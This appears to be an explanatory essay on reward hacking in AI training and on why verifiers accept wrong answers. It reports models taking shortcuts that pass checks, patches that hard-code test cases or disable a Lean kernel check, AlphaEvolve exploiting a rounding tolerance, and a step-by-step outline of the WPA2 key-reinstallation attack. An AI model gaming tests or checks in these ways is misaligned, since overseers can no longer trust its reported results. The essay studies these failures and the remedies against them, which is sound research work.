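The method checks each answer twice, with the names changed in the second check. A rule about red cars gives the right labels both times, but a list of names fails the second check because the old names no longer occur. An answer that passes only the first check counts as a shortcut. The method needs only the model's output, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

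The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The last column gives the share of hard tasks that the model solved with a rule that still worked after the renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts: basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
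| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

Helff and colleagues report totals of 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts for GPT-5-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, though their breakdown for high effort adds up to 83. More reasoning also produced many more real solutions. GPT-5-nano passed the label check on about 77% of the hard tasks but really solved 3%.

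None of the models trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o and Ministral, took a shortcut. This suggests that RLVR causes the shortcuts, but Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts either. The third, OLMo-3.1, was trained with reinforcement learning for longer and took 13.

Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from two training runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model, each about 500 steps long, that differed only in the verifier. When the label check supplied the reward, the model's scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the label-check score kept climbing while the renaming-check score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. When the renaming check supplied the reward, the two scores stayed together throughout.

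The renaming check is also exact, but its criterion is incomplete too. A list that identified each eastbound train by a full description of its cars, rather than by name, would still pass as long as no westbound train fitted the same description. The prompt specified a minimal rule, which would exclude such a list, but both checks test only the labels.

### What test suites accept

Few programs have a complete specification, so developers usually test them on chosen inputs. Suppose the tests for a sorting program use only two lists, and a program passes by storing the two answers in a table. If the criterion is to sort every list, the program passes the tests without meeting the criterion. This is an evaluation error, and more tests of the same specification would catch it. If the developers asked only for a program that passes these two tests, the program meets the criterion, and the fault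 is a criterion gap. A program that sorts every list correctly but is impossible to read also shows a criterion gap, which no number of sorting tests would reveal.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often real test suites accept wrong code. The main audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from bug reports in open-source projects. Each task includes tests and the fix that the project adopted. Rajan had Claude models write code changes that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then compared how these changes and the adopted fix behaved on further inputs.

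| Model writing the patches | Tasks that accept a patch that behaves differently from the adopted fix | Tasks where the difference appears on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the adopted fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends on how strong the search is as well as on the tests, since the newer model broke more than twice as many of the same tasks. The last column contains the clearest evaluation errors, because the bug report specifies the right behaviour and the tests didn't catch that the patch departs from it. When the difference appears only on other inputs, the bug report doesn't settle which behaviour is right, so the patch may be a valid alternative or may do something harmful that nobody thought to rule out.

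Comparing each patch with the adopted fix was essential. The first version of the audit gave 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 because it counted three tasks on which the model had written the correct fix. Some of the remaining patches are blatant. One set up the options for encrypted connections only for the exact file names in the test.

Rajan also examined patches that had passed their tests and so entered the training data of an open coding model. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different answer on a case described in the bug report. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the report more closely than the reference fix did, so even a reference fix can depart from the stated criterion. In a separate data set, two tasks had tests that covered only unrelated work, and a patch that ignored the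 reported bug earned full reward.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that tests taken from a project's history can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to validate one particular change. Adding tests may make this worse. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the bad patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the fix the project had adopted.

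It is less clear how much harm these errors do in training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) registered predictions and then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks, with either about three or about 105 tests per task. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps.

The small set inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang checked all 2,821 answers that passed the small set but failed the large one, and confirmed real errors in about 48% of them. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the small set scored only 0.20 points lower. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. Two other model families also showed no loss beyond that margin.

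The wrong answers were about as common at the start of training as at the end, and the model wrote the same ones before training. Zhang takes this as a sign that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the model was already making, without training it to look for new ones. This reading fits the data, but the data come from small models and short runs. A model as capable as those in Rajan's audit could find errors in the tests that these models never would.

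### Code that passes but that nobody would merge

A software project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, may reject code that passes its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of these, so METR scaled the results to count 68% as 100%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would not have been accepted.

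The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the reported problem. These were evaluation errors, because the tests should have caught them. Others solved the problem, but their code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. This was a criterion gap, because the tests did not check for either fault. A third group broke other parts of the project. These count as evaluation errors if the criterion includes keeping the rest of the software working, as most developers would assume.

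The two kinds of fault did not decline together as models improved. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted few additional patches because many of the additional passing patches were poorly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality. METR notes that the models could not revise their work after review, as human contributors can, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rejection rate is probably out of date.

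### Numbers that match

Checkers for mathematical constructions can be exact, but rounding often makes them inexact. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps those that score well, to 67 mathematical problems. One problem asks for a convex polygon in which every corner is equidistant from four others. The first verifier treated two distances as equal if they differed by less than a tiny tolerance. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same point, so the verifier treated unequal distances as equal.

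The problem requires exact equality, so this was an evaluation error, and better arithmetic can remove it. A verifier can use exact numbers instead of rounded ones. It can also use interval arithmetic to calculate guaranteed upper and lower bounds for each quantity, and score the worst case within them. Either method takes more work to write, but it leaves no rounding error to exploit.

More precise arithmetic can't catch an answer that has the right digits but is useless. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom discuss HorizonMath, a benchmark in which some problems ask for a formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate. A program compares the formula's value with many known digits. An answer that just listed those digits would match, and so would an instruction to find the number by trial and error. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject such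 answers. This narrows the criterion gap, but the evaluator as a whole is no longer exact.

### Proofs of a different statement

Proof assistants remove evaluation error most completely. A mathematician or AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. The verdict is reliable even when the proof is thousands of lines long and unreadable.

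A solver might still try to bypass the kernel. Rajan's audit found a benchmark task that accepted a Lean proof after the submission had turned off the kernel's check. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős uses a stricter checker called Comparator. Comparator keeps its own copy of the theorem and requires the submission to prove that exact statement. It also rejects extra assumptions and changed definitions, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment in which they run.

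The checker can't tell whether the formal statement is the one that people meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, calls an unfaithful one a misformalization and distinguishes three levels:

- *Translation.* The original text is clear, but the formal version departs from it.
- *Underspecified.* The original text leaves out details that its readers would supply, such as the exclusion of trivial cases.
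- *Source.* The original text does not state what its author intended.

If the criterion is the original text, a translation fault is an evaluation error, because it makes the whole procedure misapply the criterion. All three levels are criterion gaps for a checker that receives only the formal statement.

Such faults are fairly common even though experts review every contribution. Contributors have fixed 291 so far. An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had a slightly different meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended, so only those three could earn a solver undeserved credit.

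The answer to a problem can depend on how a single word is defined. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several standard definitions. An AI prover disproved the claim under one definition, proved it under another, and left it open under a third. When a problem Bloom chose for their benchmark had several possible readings, he picked the one that seemed closest to the spirit of the question, which was usually the hardest.

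### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle, made by the company Harmonic, solved a version of an Erdős problem that had been open for nearly thirty years. The problem starts with whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all different and at least 3, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough integer is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power of each number used at most once. The mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle the formal statement from the Formal Conjectures collection, and Aristotle produced a Lean proof that the answer is yes.

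This version has a short proof because it allows the power d⁰ = 1. List all the powers in order of size, and let x be the next one on the list. If the next unused power of dᵢ is dᵢᵉ, then the powers of dᵢ already listed add up to (dᵢᵉ − 1)/(dᵢ − 1). Since dᵢᵉ is at least x, all the listed powers together add up to at least

(x − 1) × (1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)) ≥ x − 1.

Each power is therefore at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier ones. By Brown's criterion, every positive integer is then a sum of powers from the list.

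The version in the original 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li is harder, and Aristotle's proof does not settle it. That version requires the numbers to have no common factor, and the result must hold for every k when the sums use only powers from dᵏ upwards. Without the small powers, the sum of the earlier terms can fall short of x − 1 by a fixed amount, and the argument fails.

In Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this easier question in two obscure collections published in 1997. He speculated that Erdős might have meant to ask the harder question and written it down wrongly. However, the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims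 solution to historic math puzzle*, Terence Tao said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and that nobody noticed until Alexeev tried Aristotle on the problem.

If Bloom's guess is right, the fault is in the source, not in the checker or the translation. The translation did contain an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof never used it. Normally, showing the case to the person who wrote the criterion would settle the matter, but Erdős died in 1996.

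*Formal Conjectures* uses this kind of failure to find errors in its own statements. Its maintainers regularly run AI provers on the whole collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements. The corrected statements can serve as a fixed standard for later claims. When a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, appeared in 2026, a formal proof confirmed it against a statement already in the collection, so the solver had no chance to adjust the wording.

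An agreed statement can still leave out a question that people care about. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, established two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem. Both concern a breakdown of the equations, and both allow an outside force to act on the fluid. The proof uses such a force, so it does not settle whether the equations break down without one.

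### A secure handshake that left out a step

Engineers also rely on proofs about the security of software. WPA2 is the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This handshake confirms that both sides know the password and gives them a fresh encryption key. In 2005, researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that neither side can be an impostor. Vanhoef and Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, nevertheless found a way to read traffic on networks that used it:

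1. After the third message, the device installs the key. It encrypts each packet with the key and a counter, and no counter value may occur twice with the same key.
2. The attacker blocks the device's reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and resets the counter.
4. New packets now reuse old counter values, so the device hides two different messages with the same stream of random-looking bits.

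If the attacker combines two such packets, the hidden stream cancels out:

(m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are the messages, s is the stream and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit. Anyone who knows or can guess one message can then work out the other.

The attack was consistent with the proof, because it neither reveals the key nor lets the attacker pose as either side in the handshake. As with Wentworth's definition of secrecy, the guarantee covered only what the mathematics described. The proof's model of the handshake did not cover when a device installs the key, so the theorem did not rule out installing it twice. Software makers fixed the problem by preventing devices from reinstalling a key already in use.

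### Solved problems and understanding

Even a checked proof of exactly the intended theorem may not give mathematicians everything they want. On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* gives the text in Romanian. The medalists accept that AI models can now solve major open problems, but object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. They argue that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the main goal of conceptual understanding.

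The number of solved problems used to be a useful proxy for mathematical understanding. The solution of a famous problem was a clear sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified over many years. The proxy worked because a person could rarely write a long proof without understanding it. An AI system can produce the proof without anyone gaining that understanding, so the number of solved problems may rise much faster than understanding does. This looks like a case of extremal Goodhart with an exact evaluator, because it can happen even when every proof is correct.

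The loss would be larger if the two goals also competed for something scarce. The medalists call students and ideas their profession's most precious resources, and an open problem is useful for training students partly because nobody knows the answer. Experts' time is also scarce. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) summarizes the declaration's concern that AI will produce mathematics faster than people can understand and check it. Proof assistants can take over much of the checking, but they don't speed up understanding.

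Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medalists in one of the two responses, though he grants that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. He points out that mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they don't fully understand, and that the longest human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb in full. A group of mathematicians could study a machine's proof afterwards, as they study one another's. He also thinks a true and useful theorem is worth having even if nobody understands why it holds. He would count it as a discovery rather than a loss if famous problems turned out to be easy for machines.

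The two sides therefore agree that a correct proof is an incomplete criterion, but disagree about how much is lost by using it as a target. If people can recover the ideas from a finished proof, most of the value is only delayed. Whether they do so depends partly on whether anyone rewards them for it. In a Lean Zulip (2026) discussion of 200 AI answers to Erdős problems, Joseph Myers observed that formal checking could separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 technically correct ones, but did little to show which results were interesting.

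The second response in Proofs and Prompts, by the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan, accepts the distinction between results and understanding but criticizes the declaration for blaming companies. Universities have long judged mathematicians by their publications and citations. Doğan finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. On this account, the criterion gap is much older than AI systems, which have greatly increased the optimization pressure on a measure mathematicians were already using.

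## Finding and limiting a gap that the evaluator cannot see

A proof checker gives the same result whether or not any mathematician understands the proof, so running it again can't reveal a loss of understanding. Similarly, the town's criterion, C = √x, covers only spending on roads. Suppose one town with this criterion loves its parks and a neighbouring town with the same criterion has no use for them. A given division of the budget produces the same C in both towns, so even an exact calculation of C can't show which town wants parks, and that information has to come from the residents.

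Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what this means for training a model with a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Accepted answers have E = 1 and rejected ones have E = 0. Correct answers, meaning those that do what people intended, have V = 1 and wrong ones have V = 0. The verifier may accept a wrong answer because of an evaluation error or a criterion gap. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the results also hold for an exact evaluator.

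### When wrong answers take over

Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correct answers make up p(1 − h) of the total. Training raises p but can still make correct answers rarer. If p rises from 60% to 80% while h rises from 10% to 40%, the reward goes up by a third and correct answers fall from 54% to 48%.

Whether h grows depends on how the different kinds of answer are connected inside the model. They all depend on the same weights, so a change that makes one kind more likely usually affects the others. Let g be the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log-probability of correct answers fastest. Let w be the same direction for wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and r for answers that it rejects. Moya and colleagues prove that h grows exactly when

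(w − g)·(g − r) + h|w − g|² > 0.

The first term, called leakage, is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours wrong accepted answers even more. For example, correct programs produce the outputs that the tests expect and rejected ones don't, but a program that only stores those outputs produces them too. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with h because wrong answers that already pass earn reward and so become more common.

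Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a small simulation in which the verifier accepted two thirds of answers at the start.

| Wrong share h at the start | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correct answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | rise |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | rise, then fall |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | fall |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | rise briefly, then fall |
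| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | rise |

The three runs that start at 30% differ only in what the rejected answers look like. Those answers receive no reward, but they affect the outcome because training moves the model away from them. The condition describes one moment of training and assumes exact, infinitely small steps.

Ordinary training of a small language model produced the same kind of failure. The model had to turn six digits into twelve by a given rule, and the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a twelve-digit hint with the last two digits right and a mistake in the first ten, so the model could pass by copying it. During training, the share of accepted answers rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The verifier made no mistake about the two digits it checked. Moya and colleagues had shown the model examples of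 copying beforehand, so the experiment shows that training can amplify a shortcut but doesn't show that the model would have found this one on its own.

### Three things the training record cannot provide

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and D, and the verifier accepts A and B. At least three situations fit these verdicts.

| Situation | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | wrong |
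| 2 | wrong | correct |
| 3 | correct | correct |

Training starts from the same weights in each situation. With the same random choices, the model writes the same first answer, the verifier gives the same verdict, and the weights change in the same way. This repeats at every later step, so the entire record of answers, scores, probabilities and weight changes is identical. Three limits follow for anyone who has only this record:

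- *Detection.* An alarm that goes off in situation 1 also goes off in situation 3, where no accepted answer is wrong. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate.
- *Identification.* A program that labels answer A must give the same label in situations 1 and 2, so it is wrong in one of them. If it guesses at random, its chances of error in the two situations add up to 1, and at least one of them is 50% or more.
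- *Correction.* A change to training that makes B rarer without making A rarer helps in situation 1. In situation 2, it removes correct answers and keeps the wrong ones.

The general proof starts with any assignment of correctness, V₁, that is consistent with the verifier's verdicts and defines a second one, V₂ = E − V₁. V₂ swaps correct and incorrect among the accepted answers and leaves the rejected ones unchanged.

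These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every assignment consistent with the verdicts, including absurd ones. A person who reads the answers and knows what the task requires can rule out most of these assignments. The renaming test for logical rules succeeds because its designers knew that a general rule shouldn't depend on the names of the trains. The proofs also assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer, but the limits still hold if it rejects some.

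The result is close to a truism, since a record that never contained the right labels can't supply them. It is still useful because it shows that the three situations stay just as hard to tell apart even with more queries to the same verifier, complete logs and every gradient of the reward.

### Auditing accepted answers

The most direct remedy is for someone who can recognize a correct answer to check a sample of the accepted ones. Moya and colleagues use these audits to change the training itself. Let a be the direction that raises the share of accepted answers fastest, and b the direction that raises the share of wrong accepted answers fastest, as estimated from the audits. A plain correction moves the weights by −λb, where λ sets its strength. This can also make correct answers rarer, because they depend on the same weights. The projected correction first removes the part of b that points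 along a:

u = −λ(b − (a·b/|a|²)a).

The remainder is perpendicular to a, so it doesn't change how fast acceptance is growing at that moment. If it reduces the number of wrong accepted answers, it must increase the number of correct accepted answers by the same amount.

Suppose a model has two weights, with a = (3, 0), b = (1, 1) and λ = 4. The table shows how much each change contributes to the growth rates.

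| Change to the weights | Wrong accepted answers | Correct answers | All accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +3 | +6 | +9 |
| Plain correction | −8 | −4 | −12 |
| Projected correction | −4 | +4 | 0 |

Ordinary training and the projected correction together make wrong answers rarer by 1 and correct ones more common by 10. If the correction's strength were below 3, wrong answers would still become more common.

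In the language model experiment, Moya and colleagues audited either every accepted answer or a random quarter of them. When they audited a quarter, they counted each mistake they found four times so that the estimate of b would be right on average. The figures below are averages over five runs.

| Training | Share audited | Correct answers | Wrong accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
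| Verifier's reward only | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Plain correction | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Plain correction | a quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

With the projected correction, auditing a quarter of the answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all. The audits worked. The projection mainly sped up learning and made no lasting difference. A quarter of the way through training with full audits, 85.0% of answers were correct with the projection and 65.6% without it.

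Audits would probably work less well on harder tasks. Here, the auditor was a program that knew the right answer, and any accepted answer could be audited. In a simulation where audits covered only a small fixed set of answers, wrong answers remained common. Random audits can also miss rare faults. If 1% of accepted answers share a fault, 300 random audits have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but if only one in 10,000 has the fault, the same chance requires about 30,000 audits.

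Auditors also need to be told to judge whether the answer is what people wanted, because they will miss the criterion gap if they only apply the rubric more carefully.

### Adding what was missing

Adding an omission to the criterion once someone finds it may lead the optimizer to exploit another omission, as with Dantzig's menus. Suppose a town has a budget of 100 and five equally important services, which it adds to the criterion one at a time. An optimizer that maximizes the sum of the square roots of spending on the listed services divides the money evenly among them and gives the others nothing.

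| Services listed | Spending on each listed service | V, if it is the sum of all five square roots | V, if it is the smallest of the five amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 17.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 22.4 | 20 |

When V uses square roots, each service added to the criterion raises V, even though the new plan still closes every unlisted service. If the town is only as well off as its worst service, the first four versions of the criterion are equally useless, and V does not rise until the list is complete.

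The process ends when the criterion includes everything that matters and the optimizer could sacrifice. In practice, it can end earlier if whatever is still omitted can't get much worse or the optimizer can't affect it. For sorting a list of plain numbers, two rules are enough to determine the output. In an open environment, designers can't be sure they have finished, because an omission may go unnoticed until an optimizer exploits it. Turner and Baker similarly argue that, for a grader that rejects suspicious plans to reject all the right ones, its designers would have to specify their goal adequately for every possible plan.

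Patching therefore works only if someone notices each omission and the mistakes are mild enough to allow another attempt, as when Dantzig could spit out the bouillon. Developers can find some omissions with less effort by having the verifier score test answers of known quality before training, but only if they think to write an answer with that fault. A patch can also be faulty, like the extra software tests that rejected the correct fix.

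### Limiting the pressure

Another approach is to optimize less, for example by stopping early or penalizing drift from the original model, so that an unknown omission does less harm. Moya and colleagues show that if the KL divergence from the original model is at most K, the share of wrong accepted answers can't change by more than √(K/2). With K = 0.02, the share could still rise or fall by up to 10 percentage points. A penalty can also undo progress by pulling a model that has become more accurate back toward the original.

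Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her motivating example of a criterion gap was a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by the criterion and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best one (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

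This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So whatever harm the criterion leaves out,

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

With q = 10%, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. The designers don't need to know what the harm is or whether it comes from an evaluation error or a criterion gap.

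Suppose the owner of the diamonds and the house considers plans whose yields are usually spread evenly between 0 and 10 diamonds. One plan in 10,000 yields 14 diamonds by demolishing the house, which the owner values at 1,000 diamonds.

| Choice of plan | Chance of demolition | Average diamonds | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0.01% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 8.5 |
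| Top 1% | 1% | 10.0 | about 0 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 10.4 | −90 |
| The best plan | 100% | 14 | −986 |

Picking from the top 10% keeps most of the benefit of optimization at little risk. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is safe even if we can't vouch for any particular apple. The best threshold in the table is about the top 14%, but to calculate it, the owner would have to know how often plans demolish the house and what the house is worth, which the criterion left out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilization to faulty rewards, also leaves open when an agent could set its own threshold.

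Turner and Baker object that the method only moves the problem to the choice of base distribution and threshold. They ask whether any threshold would work if every possible plan were equally likely. This is a strong objection to that distribution, since most of its high-scoring plans might be harmful. A distribution of human actions is more trustworthy, but it limits what the system can achieve. If a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of thinking of a particular excellent plan, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of choosing it.

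MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. If a system picks from the top 10% in each of six decisions, a particular combination of actions can become a million times more likely than under the base distribution. That is dangerous if six actions that are harmless alone do damage together. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, because the base distribution is then already risky.

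*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) questions whether weakening optimization is worthwhile, because it restricts useful planning as much as harmful planning. The paper also describes a narrower option, which is to shorten the system's planning horizon. Training then ignores results beyond a certain time and uses a supervisor's approval instead, so the system isn't rewarded for an early step that only makes later rewards easier to get. In 2025 experiments cited in the paper, this prevented language model agents from learning multi-step reward hacks. A shorter horizon won't help if the harm omitted from the proxy happens in a single step and the supervisor misses it too.

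### Treating the criterion as evidence

Designers usually write a criterion with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should take this into account and treat the criterion as evidence about the intent rather than as a complete statement of it. They assume that designers tend to choose criteria that work well in the environment they are designing for. In symbols,

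P(C | V) ∝ exp(β × V̄(C)),

where V̄(C) is the average true value of the behaviour that C produces in that environment, and β says how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intent:

P(V | C) ∝ P(C | V) × P(V).

In the paper's main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. The design environment contains no lava, so the designer forgets to mention it. The robot would behave the same way there whether the designer wanted it to avoid lava or didn't care about lava, so it has no evidence for either and stays uncertain about lava, while becoming fairly confident about grass.

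The robot then has to use this uncertainty. Suppose a direct route across lava scores 10 under the stated criterion and a detour scores 8. The robot thinks crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth 0, −100 or +100 to the designer.

| Route | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −100 | Lava worth +100 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 10 | −90 | 110 | 10 | −90 |
| Detour | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

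A robot that is uncertain about the true reward would still cross the lava if it maximized the average reward over the possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. But this rule also makes it avoid every unfamiliar thing, even a pot of gold.

Tests of the method used simulated maps. In one version, the robot could recognize lava correctly, but there was a criterion gap because its stated criterion gave lava an arbitrary weight. The robot learned not to rely on that weight. In another version, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, so a robot that trusted the wrong sensor would make an evaluation error. The method sent the robot to a target on which both sensors agreed. In both versions, a robot using the method entered lava much less often than one that took the criterion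 literally. In the hardest version, each square was first sorted into a familiar type of terrain and then scored, and all the methods did worse.

The method requires a list of possible intents that includes the true one, or something close to it. A robot that describes the ground only by simple combinations of red, green and blue may be unable to represent what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also needs a prior over possible intents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected it would be important to ask the designer further questions, which would make the method partly an audit.

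The central assumption also fails when the omission already mattered in the design environment. Suppose the writers of a medical rubric had seen long, padded answers and still forgot to ask for concise ones. A system that assumes they chose the rubric well would wrongly conclude that they don't mind padding. The method works best for omissions that only start to matter in new situations.

More recent work also tries to infer rewards, such as IR³ (2026), a method by Beigi and colleagues that reconstructs rewards and then targets the features it identifies as problematic. Moya and colleagues, who cite IR³, note that the guarantees of such methods depend on what they observe or assume about correctness.

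### Which fault each remedy reaches

| Remedy | Evaluation error | Criterion gap | What it needs from outside the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing C more accurately | reduces it | no effect | a clear reading of the criterion |
| Audits against the intent | reduces it | reduces it | people who can recognize a bad answer |
| Adding criteria | no direct effect, and may add errors | reduces it, one omission at a time | someone who notices each omission |
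| Quantilization | limits the harm | limits the harm | a trusted base distribution and a threshold |
| Inverse reward design | avoids some cases | avoids some cases | the design environment and a list of possible intents |

Audits and quantilization can make up for each other's weaknesses. Audits are poor at finding a fault that affects one answer in 10,000, but quantilization can keep such a fault rare. If the system picks at random from the top 10% of answers, at most one in 1,000 of its picks will have the fault. Quantilization does little about a fault that is common in the base distribution, but a few dozen audits would probably find it.
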